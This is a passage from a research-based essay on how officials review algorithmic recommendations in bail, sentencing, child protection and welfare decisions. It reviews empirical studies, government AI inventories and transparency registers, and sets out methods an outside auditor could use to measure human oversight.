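The office ends up with 80 + 30 = 110 wrong decisions, ten more than if staff had always followed the system. Its managers could still truthfully report that staff had caught 20 mistakes.

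Two rates describe how well the officials did:

detection rate = wrong recommendations that officials override ÷ all wrong recommendations

false-override rate = right recommendations that officials override ÷ all right recommendations.

Here the detection rate is 20% and the false-override rate is 3.3%. The second number looks harmless, but it applies to nine times as many cases. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, overriding reduces the number of mistakes only if

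detection rate × *e* > false-override rate × (1 − *e*).

When 10% of recommendations are wrong, the detection rate has to be more than nine times the false-override rate for reviewers to correct more mistakes than they introduce. In Lind's office it is only six times. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same officials would correct 60 mistakes and introduce about 23. But if the agency improved the system until only 20 were wrong, they would correct 4 and introduce about 33. So an agency that upgrades its software can't assume that its reviewers are still helping.

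### Outcomes that nobody sees

To measure whether human changes improve decisions, an agency has to know which recommendations were wrong, and it usually can't find out. If an algorithm recommends jail and the judge releases the defendant, the court learns whether he comes back for his hearing. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge jails him, nobody learns whether he would have come back. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes the court can observe.

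Testing the algorithm only on defendants whom judges released may mislead, because judges had reasons for releasing them, perhaps a steady job that the score ignores. They may therefore be safer than jailed defendants with the same score. Another approach is to calculate the results twice, assuming first that everyone in jail would have behaved well and then that everyone would have behaved badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried this with bail cases from a large American city and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

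Researchers can better measure whether human changes improve decisions when chance plays some part in the process. Sometimes courts assign cases to judges largely by chance, and judges differ in how many people they release. In a trial, researchers can also randomly choose which cases come with the algorithm's recommendation.

### Bail judges who did worse than their algorithm

Angelova and her co-authors used differences between judges to measure whether human changes improve decisions. Their main study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge received a report that scored, from 1 to 6, the defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of being arrested again. The algorithm recommended jail for anyone with the highest arrest score, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode it in 54% of those cases and in 12% of the cases where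 it recommended release, or 18% overall.

A lenient judge may see more missed hearings and new arrests than a strict one even if she is just as good at spotting risky defendants. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers held the release rate constant. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

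Some of the people in the algorithm's 80% had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Judges on the same kind of shift see similar defendants, and some release nearly everyone below a given score, so their records come close to showing how the whole group behaves when free. The researchers plotted each judge's rate of missed hearings and arrests against her release rate, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

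An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. Overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed a hearing or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. The result was similar when the outcome measured was only missed hearings, only new arrests, or the estimated cost of each offence to society.

They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. If the court had released everyone, about 14.7% would have missed a hearing or been arrested, but the rate among people the judges released was 15.9%. The judges seem to have jailed people who were, on average, slightly safer than those they released. This comparison with chance is less certain than the one with the algorithm because the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage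 points.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half, so the differences were not just luck. However, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, so the court could not simply have let only those judges override the algorithm. Override rates would not have helped identify them either, because the better judges overrode about as often as the rest.

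### Courts where the scores made little difference

The bail study examines whether judges improve on an algorithm. A court deciding whether to introduce one also needs to know if it would improve on the court's judges. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this with the PSA, the risk score also used in the Utah trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly selected half of first hearings to include the PSA and its recommendation. The official in charge then chose between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money before release, and a signature bond, which does not.

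Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data. They dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing the two halves of the trial. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each half has 1,000 defendants. Because defendants were assigned at random, about the same number in each half would behave well on a signature bond, although nobody knows that number. If 600 well-behaved people get signature bonds without the PSA and 580 get them with it, the PSA must have led to about 20 more cases of needless cash bail. The unknown total cancels out in the comparison, so the researchers could estimate the difference in mistakes without knowing how many either half contained.

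Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy of those decisions, whether they counted missed hearings, new arrests or arrests for violent crime.

The final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion about what happened to defendants. The PSA changed some decisions noticeably. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond with the PSA and 58% without it. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended, and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

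Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at distinguishing risky defendants in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect bail decisions could hardly have reduced crime, and the crime rate was a weak test of whether decisions improved, though still a fair test of whether the county got the benefits it had hoped for.

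Judges in Virginia also changed their decisions without an obvious benefit when the state introduced risk scores for sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety. They also found no detectable fall in incarceration, although judges had explicit instructions that the scores were meant to reduce it, according to HDSI's (2021) announcement of a talk by Stevenson at Harvard. In an earlier version of the study, people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

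### Child-protection workers who noticed wrong scores

Studies of child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are more encouraging about human judgement. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The worker sees a risk score that a computer calculates from public records.

For a time, a technical fault put wrong values into the tool's calculation, so some families' scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each family should have had with the one the worker saw. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

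This is direct evidence that officials can distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment did not do. But the workers were catching scores that the software had miscalculated. If a family has a long history with the agency and its score is low because the software failed to count that history, someone who looks at the record may see that the score makes no sense. A correctly calculated score can also be a bad prediction, even when nothing in the record looks odd. The fault is therefore better evidence of how workers respond to broken software than of how well they would correct an ordinary forecast.

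*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) examines four years of the county's decisions and draws on interviews that Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues held with workers. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of Black children selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

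Whether the smaller gap meant better decisions depends on what caused the larger one. If the algorithm overstated the risk to Black children because their families appear more often in public records, the workers were correcting a mistake. If some of the extra children were in real danger, leaving them out meant missing children who needed protection. The effect on predictive accuracy was less clear than the effect on the gap, and depended partly on how the researchers measured accuracy.

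### Why the results point both ways

These studies seem to disagree partly because they made different comparisons.

| Place | What researchers compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Judges with an algorithm, and the algorithm alone | Missed hearings and new arrests at the same release rate | About 90% of judges did worse |
| Dane County | Judges with and without recommendations | Needless cash bail, and signature bonds followed by misconduct | No significant difference |
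| Virginia | Sentencing with and without risk scores | Public safety and incarceration | No detectable gain |
| Allegheny County | Workers' responses to wrong and correct scores | How often they followed the tool | They followed wrong scores less |
| Allegheny County | Workers with the tool, and the tool alone | Racial gap in investigations | The gap was smaller with workers |

A score can fail to help judges even if following it would lead to better decisions than theirs, because they may ignore it when it is right. So the first two results could both be true of the same court.

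Another result from Dane County is harder to reconcile with the bail study. Ben-Michael and his co-authors also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judges. But the PSA also recommended cash bail more often overall. In the cases that judges decided without seeing the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and the judges imposed it on 25%. A system that recommends more bail will usually recommend more needless bail, however well it ranks defendants by risk. The bail study avoided this problem by holding the release rate constant. Both methods are reasonable. Comparing actual recommendations is more useful to a county that plans to adopt the PSA unchanged. If a county can move the cut-offs, it will care more about how well the PSA ranks people, which the bail study's method is better suited to measure.

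The same researchers tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the PSA's inputs and found that it was also harsher than the judges. This result is little evidence of how newer models would perform, or of what a model could do with more than a short list of facts about each defendant.

The algorithms also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool locally, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. In Dane County, the PSA only weakly distinguished high-risk from low-risk defendants. Officials can improve decisions more by departing from a weak tool than from a strong one, as the calculation for Lind's office showed.

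Officials can improve on an algorithm only if they have information it lacks or make better use of the same information. The bail judges had little chance to learn more. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers heard what the caller said about the child. Lind could also have information the system lacked if she read Pryce's medical notes or phoned him.

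But extra information can also make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues found that the better and worse judges in their study used the facts available to the algorithm in almost the same way, and differed mainly in how they used other information. The worse judges were especially reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an address in another state, though neither predicted risk particularly well. They were also more likely than the better judges to release people whom court staff had flagged for serious concerns, such as a threat to the community, even though these flags did predict trouble. In a survey, the worse judges attached more importance to race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

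The worse judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After a judge in this group heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while already on release, the judge's release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no detectable change. Such a case is almost no help in predicting whether the next defendant will turn up in court.

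Making judges follow the algorithm more often may not improve their decisions. Just before elections, judges followed more recommendations to jail people, but missed hearings and arrests changed little, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. An agency has to look at which recommendations officials follow, because the added agreement could come from cases where the advice was poor.

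### Which cases to hand over

If officials do better than the system in some cases and worse in others, the agency could try to divide the cases between them. Greenwood and colleagues show that the best system for such a division may be less accurate overall than other systems. In their model, a person delegates either all or none of the cases that look alike to her, and she does not review the results.

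Suppose half the claims in Lind's office look simple to her and half look complicated. She gets 88% of the simple-looking ones right and 85% of the others. The agency can buy one of two systems.

| | Simple-looking claims | Complicated-looking claims | System alone | Lind and the system together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% right | 80% right | 85% | 87.5% |
| System B | 96% right | 60% right | 78% | 90.5% |

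With either system, Lind gives it the simple-looking claims and decides the rest herself. System B's poor results on complicated claims do no harm because she never gives it any. If an agency tested both systems without officials and chose the more accurate one, it would buy A and get worse decisions than with B.

This advantage depends on Lind knowing what each system is good at. If a backlog builds up and her manager tells her to hand over everything, B becomes much worse than A. In the model, the designer also adapts the machine to the cases people give it, and Greenwood and her co-authors prove that finding the best design is computationally hard in general. In their simulations, repeatedly adjusting the machine to how people use it often worked well but did not always find the best design.

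In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the trial data to work out when judges should see the PSA. Their best rule would show it only for defendants with a warning of violence and fairly high scores for missing court and new crime. This would reduce the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it, since selecting cases can't achieve much if the recommendation is rarely useful.

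Officials may also have to choose which disagreements with the algorithm to act on. A caseworker who moves one family into better housing may use the last available place, and one who overrides too often may annoy her manager. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who can make only a fixed number of overrides over a series of cases. In each case she sees how much good an override would do, and should use one only if this exceeds the value of saving it for later.

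For example, suppose that the recommendation is already the best choice in half of all cases, and that in the other half an override would do between 0 and 10 units of good, with every amount equally likely. Counting the first half as 0, the average gain is 2.5. If Lind has one override and two cases left, she should use it on the first case only if the gain is above 2.5, because she can expect to gain 2.5 by saving it for the second. With three cases left, the threshold for the first rises to about 3.9, because she has two more chances to find a larger gain.

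How often an official should override the algorithm depends on how unequal the gains from overriding are, not on their overall size. If a few cases matter far more than the rest, as when a family is in immediate danger, she should save her overrides for them. If all the gains are similar, she should use her overrides early. A low override rate could mean that she is saving her overrides for emergencies. The detection rate would make her look careless, because it counts a small mistake she knowingly let pass the same as a serious one she missed.

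Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards whichever service had places free, which fits the model. They also departed from the usual rule most on Mondays and early in the financial year, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could explain this. The researchers reconstructed the usual rule from past decisions, so some apparent overrides may only be errors in the reconstruction.

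### Decisions with more than one aim

In the housing model, the default rule gives the place to the household in greatest need, and an override gives it to the household that would benefit most. Neither choice is a factual mistake. This suggests an objection to everything above, which is that if the law asks officials to weigh several aims, testing accuracy on only one of them will mean counting legitimate judgements as errors.

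The objection is weakest against the bail study. Judges in that city may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime, and they are told explicitly not to pursue other goals, so jailing a man because he seems disrespectful serves no legitimate aim that the algorithm neglects. The researchers also checked whether the less accurate judges were fairer between races. About a third of judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. A narrower weakness is that the test counts arrests, and the police may arrest some people more readily than others for the same behaviour.

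Sentencing is different because judges may also consider punishment, blame and the chance of reform. A 19-year-old is usually more likely to reoffend than a man of 50, but a judge may properly treat his youth as a reason for leniency. If she overrides a high score for that reason and he reoffends, her sentence may still have been right, even though the prediction was correct. Stevenson and Doleac found that the Virginia judges departed systematically from the recommendations, in ways that suggested other aims. They also found that using the scores led to neither the safety nor the lower incarceration that the state wanted, but this can't show that the judges sentenced badly.

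Still, officials can cite "other aims" to excuse almost any override afterwards. To guard against this, an agency could say in advance which aims count, then check whether officials pursue them consistently. If judges say they are lenient because of youth, they should be lenient to young defendants of every race. An agency can also publish how much worse one kind of mistake must be than the other for the overrides to be worthwhile. In Lind's office, suppose the 20 corrected mistakes were wrongful refusals and the 30 new ones were grants to people who did not qualify. The overrides added 10 mistakes overall, but they still did more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Many people would think it is, given what can happen to a man like Pryce without help.

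The Dane County researchers did a version of this. For missed hearings, the data favoured judges over the PSA alone if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a missed hearing. For violent crime, the data favoured judges even if needless cash bail is only about a third as bad as a signature bond followed by a violent arrest. Below those weights the results were unclear, and the data did not favour the PSA alone at any weight tested.

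The only legal test for Pryce's claim is "substantial need", and no later event can prove whether he met it. A hospital admission would be a poor substitute, for the same reason that it was a poor outcome for the score to predict. The agency could instead give a random sample of complete files to experienced assessors who see neither the recommendation nor Lind's decision. If two of them decide each file separately and a third settles disagreements, the agency can estimate both the detection rate and the false-override rate. The assessors will sometimes disagree about what counts as substantial need. If they disagree on 15% of files, a difference of one or two percentage points between Lind and the system is only weak evidence that one decides better than the other.

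## What an outside auditor can establish

An agency can have experienced assessors decide its cases again at any time. An outsider, such as a national auditor, an ombudsman or a claimant's lawyer, usually has to start with what the agency publishes. Several governments now publish lists of their algorithms, but these contain little about how officials use the algorithms.

### Who had to answer the US questionnaire

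The US federal inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. In a November 2026 study, Das and colleagues traced the same systems from one release to the next. Agencies fill in a questionnaire for each use of AI, but in 2025 they had to answer the questions about staff training, testing, monitoring and appeals only for systems in operation that they had themselves classified as high-impact. That classification depends on the "principal basis" test, so an agency that regards a score as one minor factor does not have to describe how officials handle it.

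The researchers matched 272 systems that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. In 2025, agencies left 44 of them out of the high-impact category. They labelled 16 of these "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which required a justification. They labelled the other 28 "not high-impact", which didn't require one, and they gave no explanation for 18 of those.

PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, although both entries had been classified as rights-impacting a year earlier. The two offices may use the score differently, which could justify the different classifications. But the high-impact label triggered the requirement to report on training and appeals, so the Bureau, which runs the prisons, did not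 have to report on them.

Agencies supplied 109 written justifications, but these contained only 69 distinct texts. All 32 from the Department of Justice used the same sentence, which restated the official definition. In one entry, the Department of Homeland Security explained that staff could use the results only as investigative leads, but it did not explain how analysts weigh a match against other evidence.

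Agencies also gave little information about safeguards. They left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (45%) of the high-impact systems in operation. Only 18% of these systems had established training for their operators. The Department of Justice reported that all its training was in progress, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left every answer about training blank. Even the agencies with established training did not describe what operators learned about overriding the system.

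An agency that left the training question blank may still have trained people. Veterans Affairs completed most of its answers after an April 2026 deadline and moved its remaining systems into categories that did not require answers. Das and colleagues studied only what agencies wrote, so their findings are better evidence of how agencies fill in forms than of how officials work.

An auditor should keep old copies of these inventories. According to the 2024 entry for Hurricane Score, a Homeland Security tool, there was an established process for contesting its results. According to the 2025 entry, the law barred an appeal. Nobody explained the change, and someone who read only the 2025 entry would not know about it.

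### Avola and the caseworker's final say

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a more direct claim about human involvement, made in the public algorithm register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register lists 18 systems in use. One of them, Avola, applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation. According to the register, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say.

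To test how much an outsider could learn from this, the researchers interviewed city staff. They then asked six people from the city, the municipal ombudsman and campaign groups to draw the people, organisations and checks around Avola. They used a method from industrial safety to work out how each check might fail.

A legal adviser from one of the campaign groups noted that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The study suggests that caseworkers may be short of time, and that if they depart from Avola's recommendation, they may have to write a report and have quality-assurance staff check whether the departure was justified. Disagreeing could then be much more work than agreeing, as in Lind's office.

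The register also records that the city assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but gives only the word "yes" for each. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence of rights violations. But in response to the form's question about which error measures it used, the city answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without counting errors, the city can't know whether they are marginal or how many its caseworkers catch.

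No caseworkers took part in the study, and its accounts of failure are hypothetical, so it does not establish that caseworkers defer to Avola. They may agree with Avola because it applies the law correctly. The study does show that an outsider could not tell from the register which of these is true, and that even the internal documents did not settle the question.

### British records and the regulator's evidence

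UK public bodies describe their algorithmic tools in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Central government must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. There were 59 records in May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) and 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has 136.

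Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity, started a register in February 2023 with 41 tools, when the official one described only six. The two totals can't be compared directly, because the charity's register includes tools used by police forces and councils, which do not have to publish official records. The charity's register had grown to 55 tools by October 2023, and *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) still used that figure. It also marks tools that risk discrimination and those for which no data protection or equality assessment exists.

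Official records can leave out a lot. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* notes that some information could prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people to game a process. These concerns are reasonable, but they could also justify withholding a fraud model's threshold or a supplier's error rates, which an auditor would want to see. In March 2026 the government evaluated how far the records increased public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Whether the records are accurate is a separate question, since a reassuring but wrong record could also increase trust.

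The ICO has looked more closely at what people do with scores, though in recruitment rather than benefits. In one of its case studies, a tool labels job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates, so applicants in the same process could get very different amounts of human attention.

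Survey results are more reassuring. In one survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations adopting AI reported checking its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. The hiring manager's employer could honestly have reported that it checked outputs.

There is less evidence about British benefit decisions. Local Government Lawyer's *No evidence benefits claimants subjected to harms or financial detriment* reports that an earlier ICO inquiry found no evidence that councils' use of algorithms had harmed claimants. That is reassuring about harm, but it doesn't show that officials exercised judgement, because an official can rubber-stamp a correct recommendation without harming anyone. In its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), the ICO promised conclusions later that year from its work with government departments, including the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP).

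### Mapping where people can act

An auditor with access to Lind's office could begin by following several claims from application to appeal and marking every point where somebody could change the result. Those people would include the analyst who interpreted "income" and the manager who set the threshold at 50, as well as Lind. The auditor would also see whether some claims never reach a person.

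An agency's map of its decision process supports a claim that a person could have affected the decision at a particular point, but not that anyone did. The agency could exaggerate human involvement by including people with no influence, such as a clerk who types in answers or a director who receives monthly totals. It could also copy the procedure from a manual that nobody follows. The auditor should therefore ask front-line staff to draw their own map, and compare both maps with the history of real cases.

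Outsiders can help too. In the Dutch workshops, campaigners added ways to complain that were missing from the register, and city staff added the elected officials who commission the systems.

### Checking power, permissions and training

For each person on the map, the auditor needs to know whether the law and the software let that person change the result, and whether they know enough to do it well. Checking only one of these can mislead the auditor. For example, the software for Australia's aged care portal has an override function, but assessors are not allowed to use it to change somebody's level of ongoing home support.

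The auditor could try to enter an override in a test copy of the system, then read the guidance and emails that managers send about overrides. Interviews without a manager in the room might show whether staff feel free to disagree.

Together these checks can establish that Lind was able to change the result. An agency could still game them by granting the power and then questioning everyone who uses it. It could also count attendance at a course as competence, so a better test would be to ask officials what a score of 41 means and what might make it wrong.

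### Reading the logs

The auditor next needs a log of what officials did. This invented extract covers three refusals that the system recommended to Lind.

| Claim | First judgement | Final decision | Reason given | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grant | Refuse | "Low need" | 2 minutes |
| B | Refuse | Refuse | Medical notes show he cooks and manages stairs | 14 minutes |
| C | Grant | Grant | Score leaves out a second stroke in March | 16 minutes |

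Lind switched to the recommendation in claim A, agreed with it in B and overrode it in C. If the log left out Lind's first judgement, A and B would both appear as agreement. With the measures described earlier, logs like this can support claims about how often officials depart from recommendations or give up their own view, but not about whether the officials were right.

Staff can game any number that managers watch. Suppose an auditor criticises a low override rate and the agency sets a 5% quota in response. If the system is wrong in 10% of 1,000 claims and busy staff choose 50 to override at random, they will correct about 5 mistakes and make about 45 new ones. Staff could also meet the quota with trivial changes, such as moving an award from 6 hours of care to 6.5. The ICO's 2019 advice, which Data Protection Report summarised, avoids part of this problem because it does not treat frequent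 agreement with the system alone as a failure.

Officials can also invent reasons, and a language model could write a different plausible one for every refusal. With a record of which documents Lind opened, an auditor could catch her citing medical notes she never opened, but could not tell whether she had read the notes she did open.

### Deciding a sample again

Independent officials could then decide a sample of the same claims without seeing the recommendation, as in the blind review suggested earlier for Lind's agency. The results can provide evidence of both how much the recommendation influences decisions and how often the office makes mistakes.

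The auditor has to choose the sample, because an agency could otherwise supply its easiest or best-documented files. The sample should include claims that software decided before anyone saw them. The independent officials also need the original documents, because if they read the system's summary they could miss the same facts Lind did. Any refusal letter should be removed from the file so that they can't see the result. An agency could also choose officials it has trained to apply the system's criteria, which would make agreement likely.

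*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes tools that sort work permit applications and automatically approve the eligibility of routine ones. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. An ongoing quality check compares officers' findings on eligibility with the tools' approvals.

The department concludes that this check ensures the tools have not introduced bias, but the check cannot establish that. The assessment does not state that the officers were unaware of the tools' results, and if they knew, automation bias might explain their agreement. The check also covers only approvals, so it would not detect a tool that wrongly sent certain applicants to the slower manual queue, or an officer who became suspicious of applicants because the tool had not approved them.

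### Inserting known errors

An auditor could add files with known errors to the normal queue to test whether officials catch them, which officials' agreement with the algorithm on ordinary files does not show. One file might contain someone else's income, and another might have a summary that omits a recent stroke. To avoid affecting any claimant, the auditor would adapt closed cases, use false names and stop any letters from going out.

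The test also needs files in which the recommendation is right. Otherwise, an official who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

The results would indicate how well officials detect these particular errors in normal conditions, but not necessarily how well they detect subtler ones. An agency could easily raise its score by choosing absurd errors, such as a claimant born in 1890, or by telling staff which week the test would happen. The results would also be more precise for a whole office than for one official. If Lind caught 12 of 20 errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

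### Comparing offices and groups

Finally, the auditor can compare all these results across offices, types of case and groups of claimants, because an overall average may hide differences in how much human judgement people get.

Suppose a hiring manager like the one in the ICO's case study has 1,000 applicants. She spends six minutes on each of the 200 rated green, two minutes on each of the 300 rated amber, and six seconds on each of the 500 rated red. Her average of nearly two minutes per applicant might look acceptable, even though she spent only six seconds on each of half the applicants.

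A difference between groups does not by itself prove unfair treatment. One office may override more often because it handles harder claims. The auditor can compare similar claims, or use the independent decisions to check whether the overrides at that office are also better. An agency could hide a difference by reporting a bad office and a good one as a single region, or by choosing categories after seeing the results. The auditor should choose the comparisons in advance to prevent this.

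Such checks seem uncommon. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that only a few of the employers the ICO spoke to reviewed their outcomes for bias regularly.

### What governments have tried

Governments and researchers have used parts of this procedure, but there is no published example of a government using all of it on one system.

| Step | Closest use so far | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Map | A Dutch city helped researchers map Avola | Mapping as a routine requirement |
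| Powers and training | US agencies report on training for some systems | Independent tests of software permissions |
| Logs | Australia's health department planned to monitor overrides in aged care | Recording first judgements in ordinary casework |
| Second decisions | IRCC compares officers' findings with its tools' approvals | Outside officials deciding again without the recommendation |
| Known errors | A software fault in Allegheny County tested child-protection workers by accident | Deliberate tests in benefits or immigration |
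| Comparisons | Researchers have compared judges, and racial groups in child protection | Regular publication by office and group |

Trials in Utah and Dane County went further than benefit agencies have by hiding recommendations from judges in randomly chosen cases. They are good evidence that a public body can do this without stopping its work, but they were research projects with an end date, not permanent audits.

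Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want to give British courts more of this information. They propose adding algorithmic audits to the duty of candour, which requires a public body to be open with the court when somebody challenges its decision. These audits would help with systems already under challenge. They also want mandatory impact assessments before a government uses a system, but at that stage officials would not yet have developed any habits for an auditor to measure.

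### Contractors and official secrecy

Contractors own much of the software and may hold the logs. In the Dutch case, the Avola software sent incident reports to its developer, but a campaigner could not tell whether the reports described mistakes in people's claims or only technical faults. The developer may have tested its product carefully, but the city's assessment did not include the results.

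An auditor can do most of the audit without the source code, because she can compare recommendations with decisions, and insert test files, without knowing how the software calculates a score. She needs the logs and a test copy of the system. An agency should require both in the contract, since it will have less bargaining power once its staff depend on the software.

Agencies keep secrets too. IRCC answered "no" in its assessment when asked whether the algorithm is a trade secret, so the question added nothing to the system's risk score. But the department does not disclose the tools' rules or the spreadsheets that officers receive, because it wants to protect the immigration system from abuse. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study of visitor visas and study permits, which found that automated sorting affects results before an officer signs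 a refusal and that almost nobody outside the department can see how. Giving an auditor confidential access would address much of the department's concern, though applicants would have to trust the auditor.

Plans to publish later can also delay scrutiny. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) withheld information about AI tools because it planned to include the information in official transparency records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled in *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), a freedom of information case, that the department could not rely on the exemption for information intended for future publication.

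### Privacy, cost and small numbers

Pryce could request his own data and might learn that Lind spent one minute on his claim. But Counsel's *Automated state decision making* points out that such a request needs the person's consent and produces information only about that case. A wider audit means letting outsiders read medical notes. Removing names helps protect privacy, but removing every identifying detail could also remove the facts that show whether someone needs care. The auditor may have to read full files inside the agency and publish only totals.

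The logs also record officials' work in great detail. If managers use them for discipline, officials will have a stronger incentive to invent reasons and inflate their times. An agency could let the auditor see individual records while managers see only results for the whole office.

The cost of answering an outsider's request for information can prevent an audit from starting. In *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2026), the regulator, the ICO, allowed DWP to refuse a request about its algorithms because answering would cost more than the legal limit. An agency that keeps poor records may find it easier to refuse, because those records cost more to search.

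The audit need not take much staff time. Suppose two officials each review the same 400 of the 50,000 claims that Lind's agency decides in a year, and a third decides the 60 on which they disagree. At 15 minutes a claim, this takes 215 hours, less than 2% of the time needed to read every file properly. Preparing the files and checking the logs would add to this.

If the officials find 40 wrong decisions among the 400, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%, which is precise enough to be useful. But if the sample covers ten offices equally, each contributes only 40 files. An office with four wrong decisions could have a true error rate from about 3% to 24%, so a ranking of offices would mostly reflect chance. Estimates for small groups of claimants would be similarly imprecise, and publishing them might also identify people. The auditor could combine several years of files to get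 a larger sample, though the agency may have changed its software during that time.

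## Which judgements a government may delegate

An auditor can measure how much of a decision an official leaves to a system, but someone still has to judge whether that is appropriate. Lawyers and scholars disagree, partly because some care most about discretion and others about the individual, accuracy, accountability or public consent. Two invented decisions help to compare their positions. In the first, a city gives a free travel pass to every resident aged 65 or over. In the second, the city's child-protection service has to decide whether to take a four-year-old girl, Ana, from her parents after two reports of neglect.

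### Decisions that leave no choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency fully automate a decision only if a law permits this and the agency has no discretion or leeway in interpretation. The main argument for this is that an official has nothing to add when the law allows only one answer. If a resident turned 65 last month, he gets the pass, and an official who thought otherwise would be wrong. Green makes a similar distinction between rules fixed in advance, which a government may be able to automate, and standards, which call for discretion.

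Even plain rules need interpretation. Some immigrants' papers give only a year of birth. A woman who spends every winter with her daughter in another city may or may not count as a "resident". If the programmers settle such points wrongly, the mistake affects everyone in the same position, as it did with South Africa's grants. An agency could also hide a judgement inside a points formula.

A defender of the German rule can reply that officials can interpret "resident" once, publish their answer and deal with doubtful cases themselves. Section 24 of the same Act also requires an agency that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated procedure would miss. The rule therefore works well for the travel pass, provided that the agency checks the statute, not its own software, for discretion. The rule prohibits automating Ana's case. If the law allows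 removal when a child is "likely to suffer serious harm", a programmer who turned that phrase into a formula would be making a choice that legislators left to whoever examines the case.

### Duties that come with discretion

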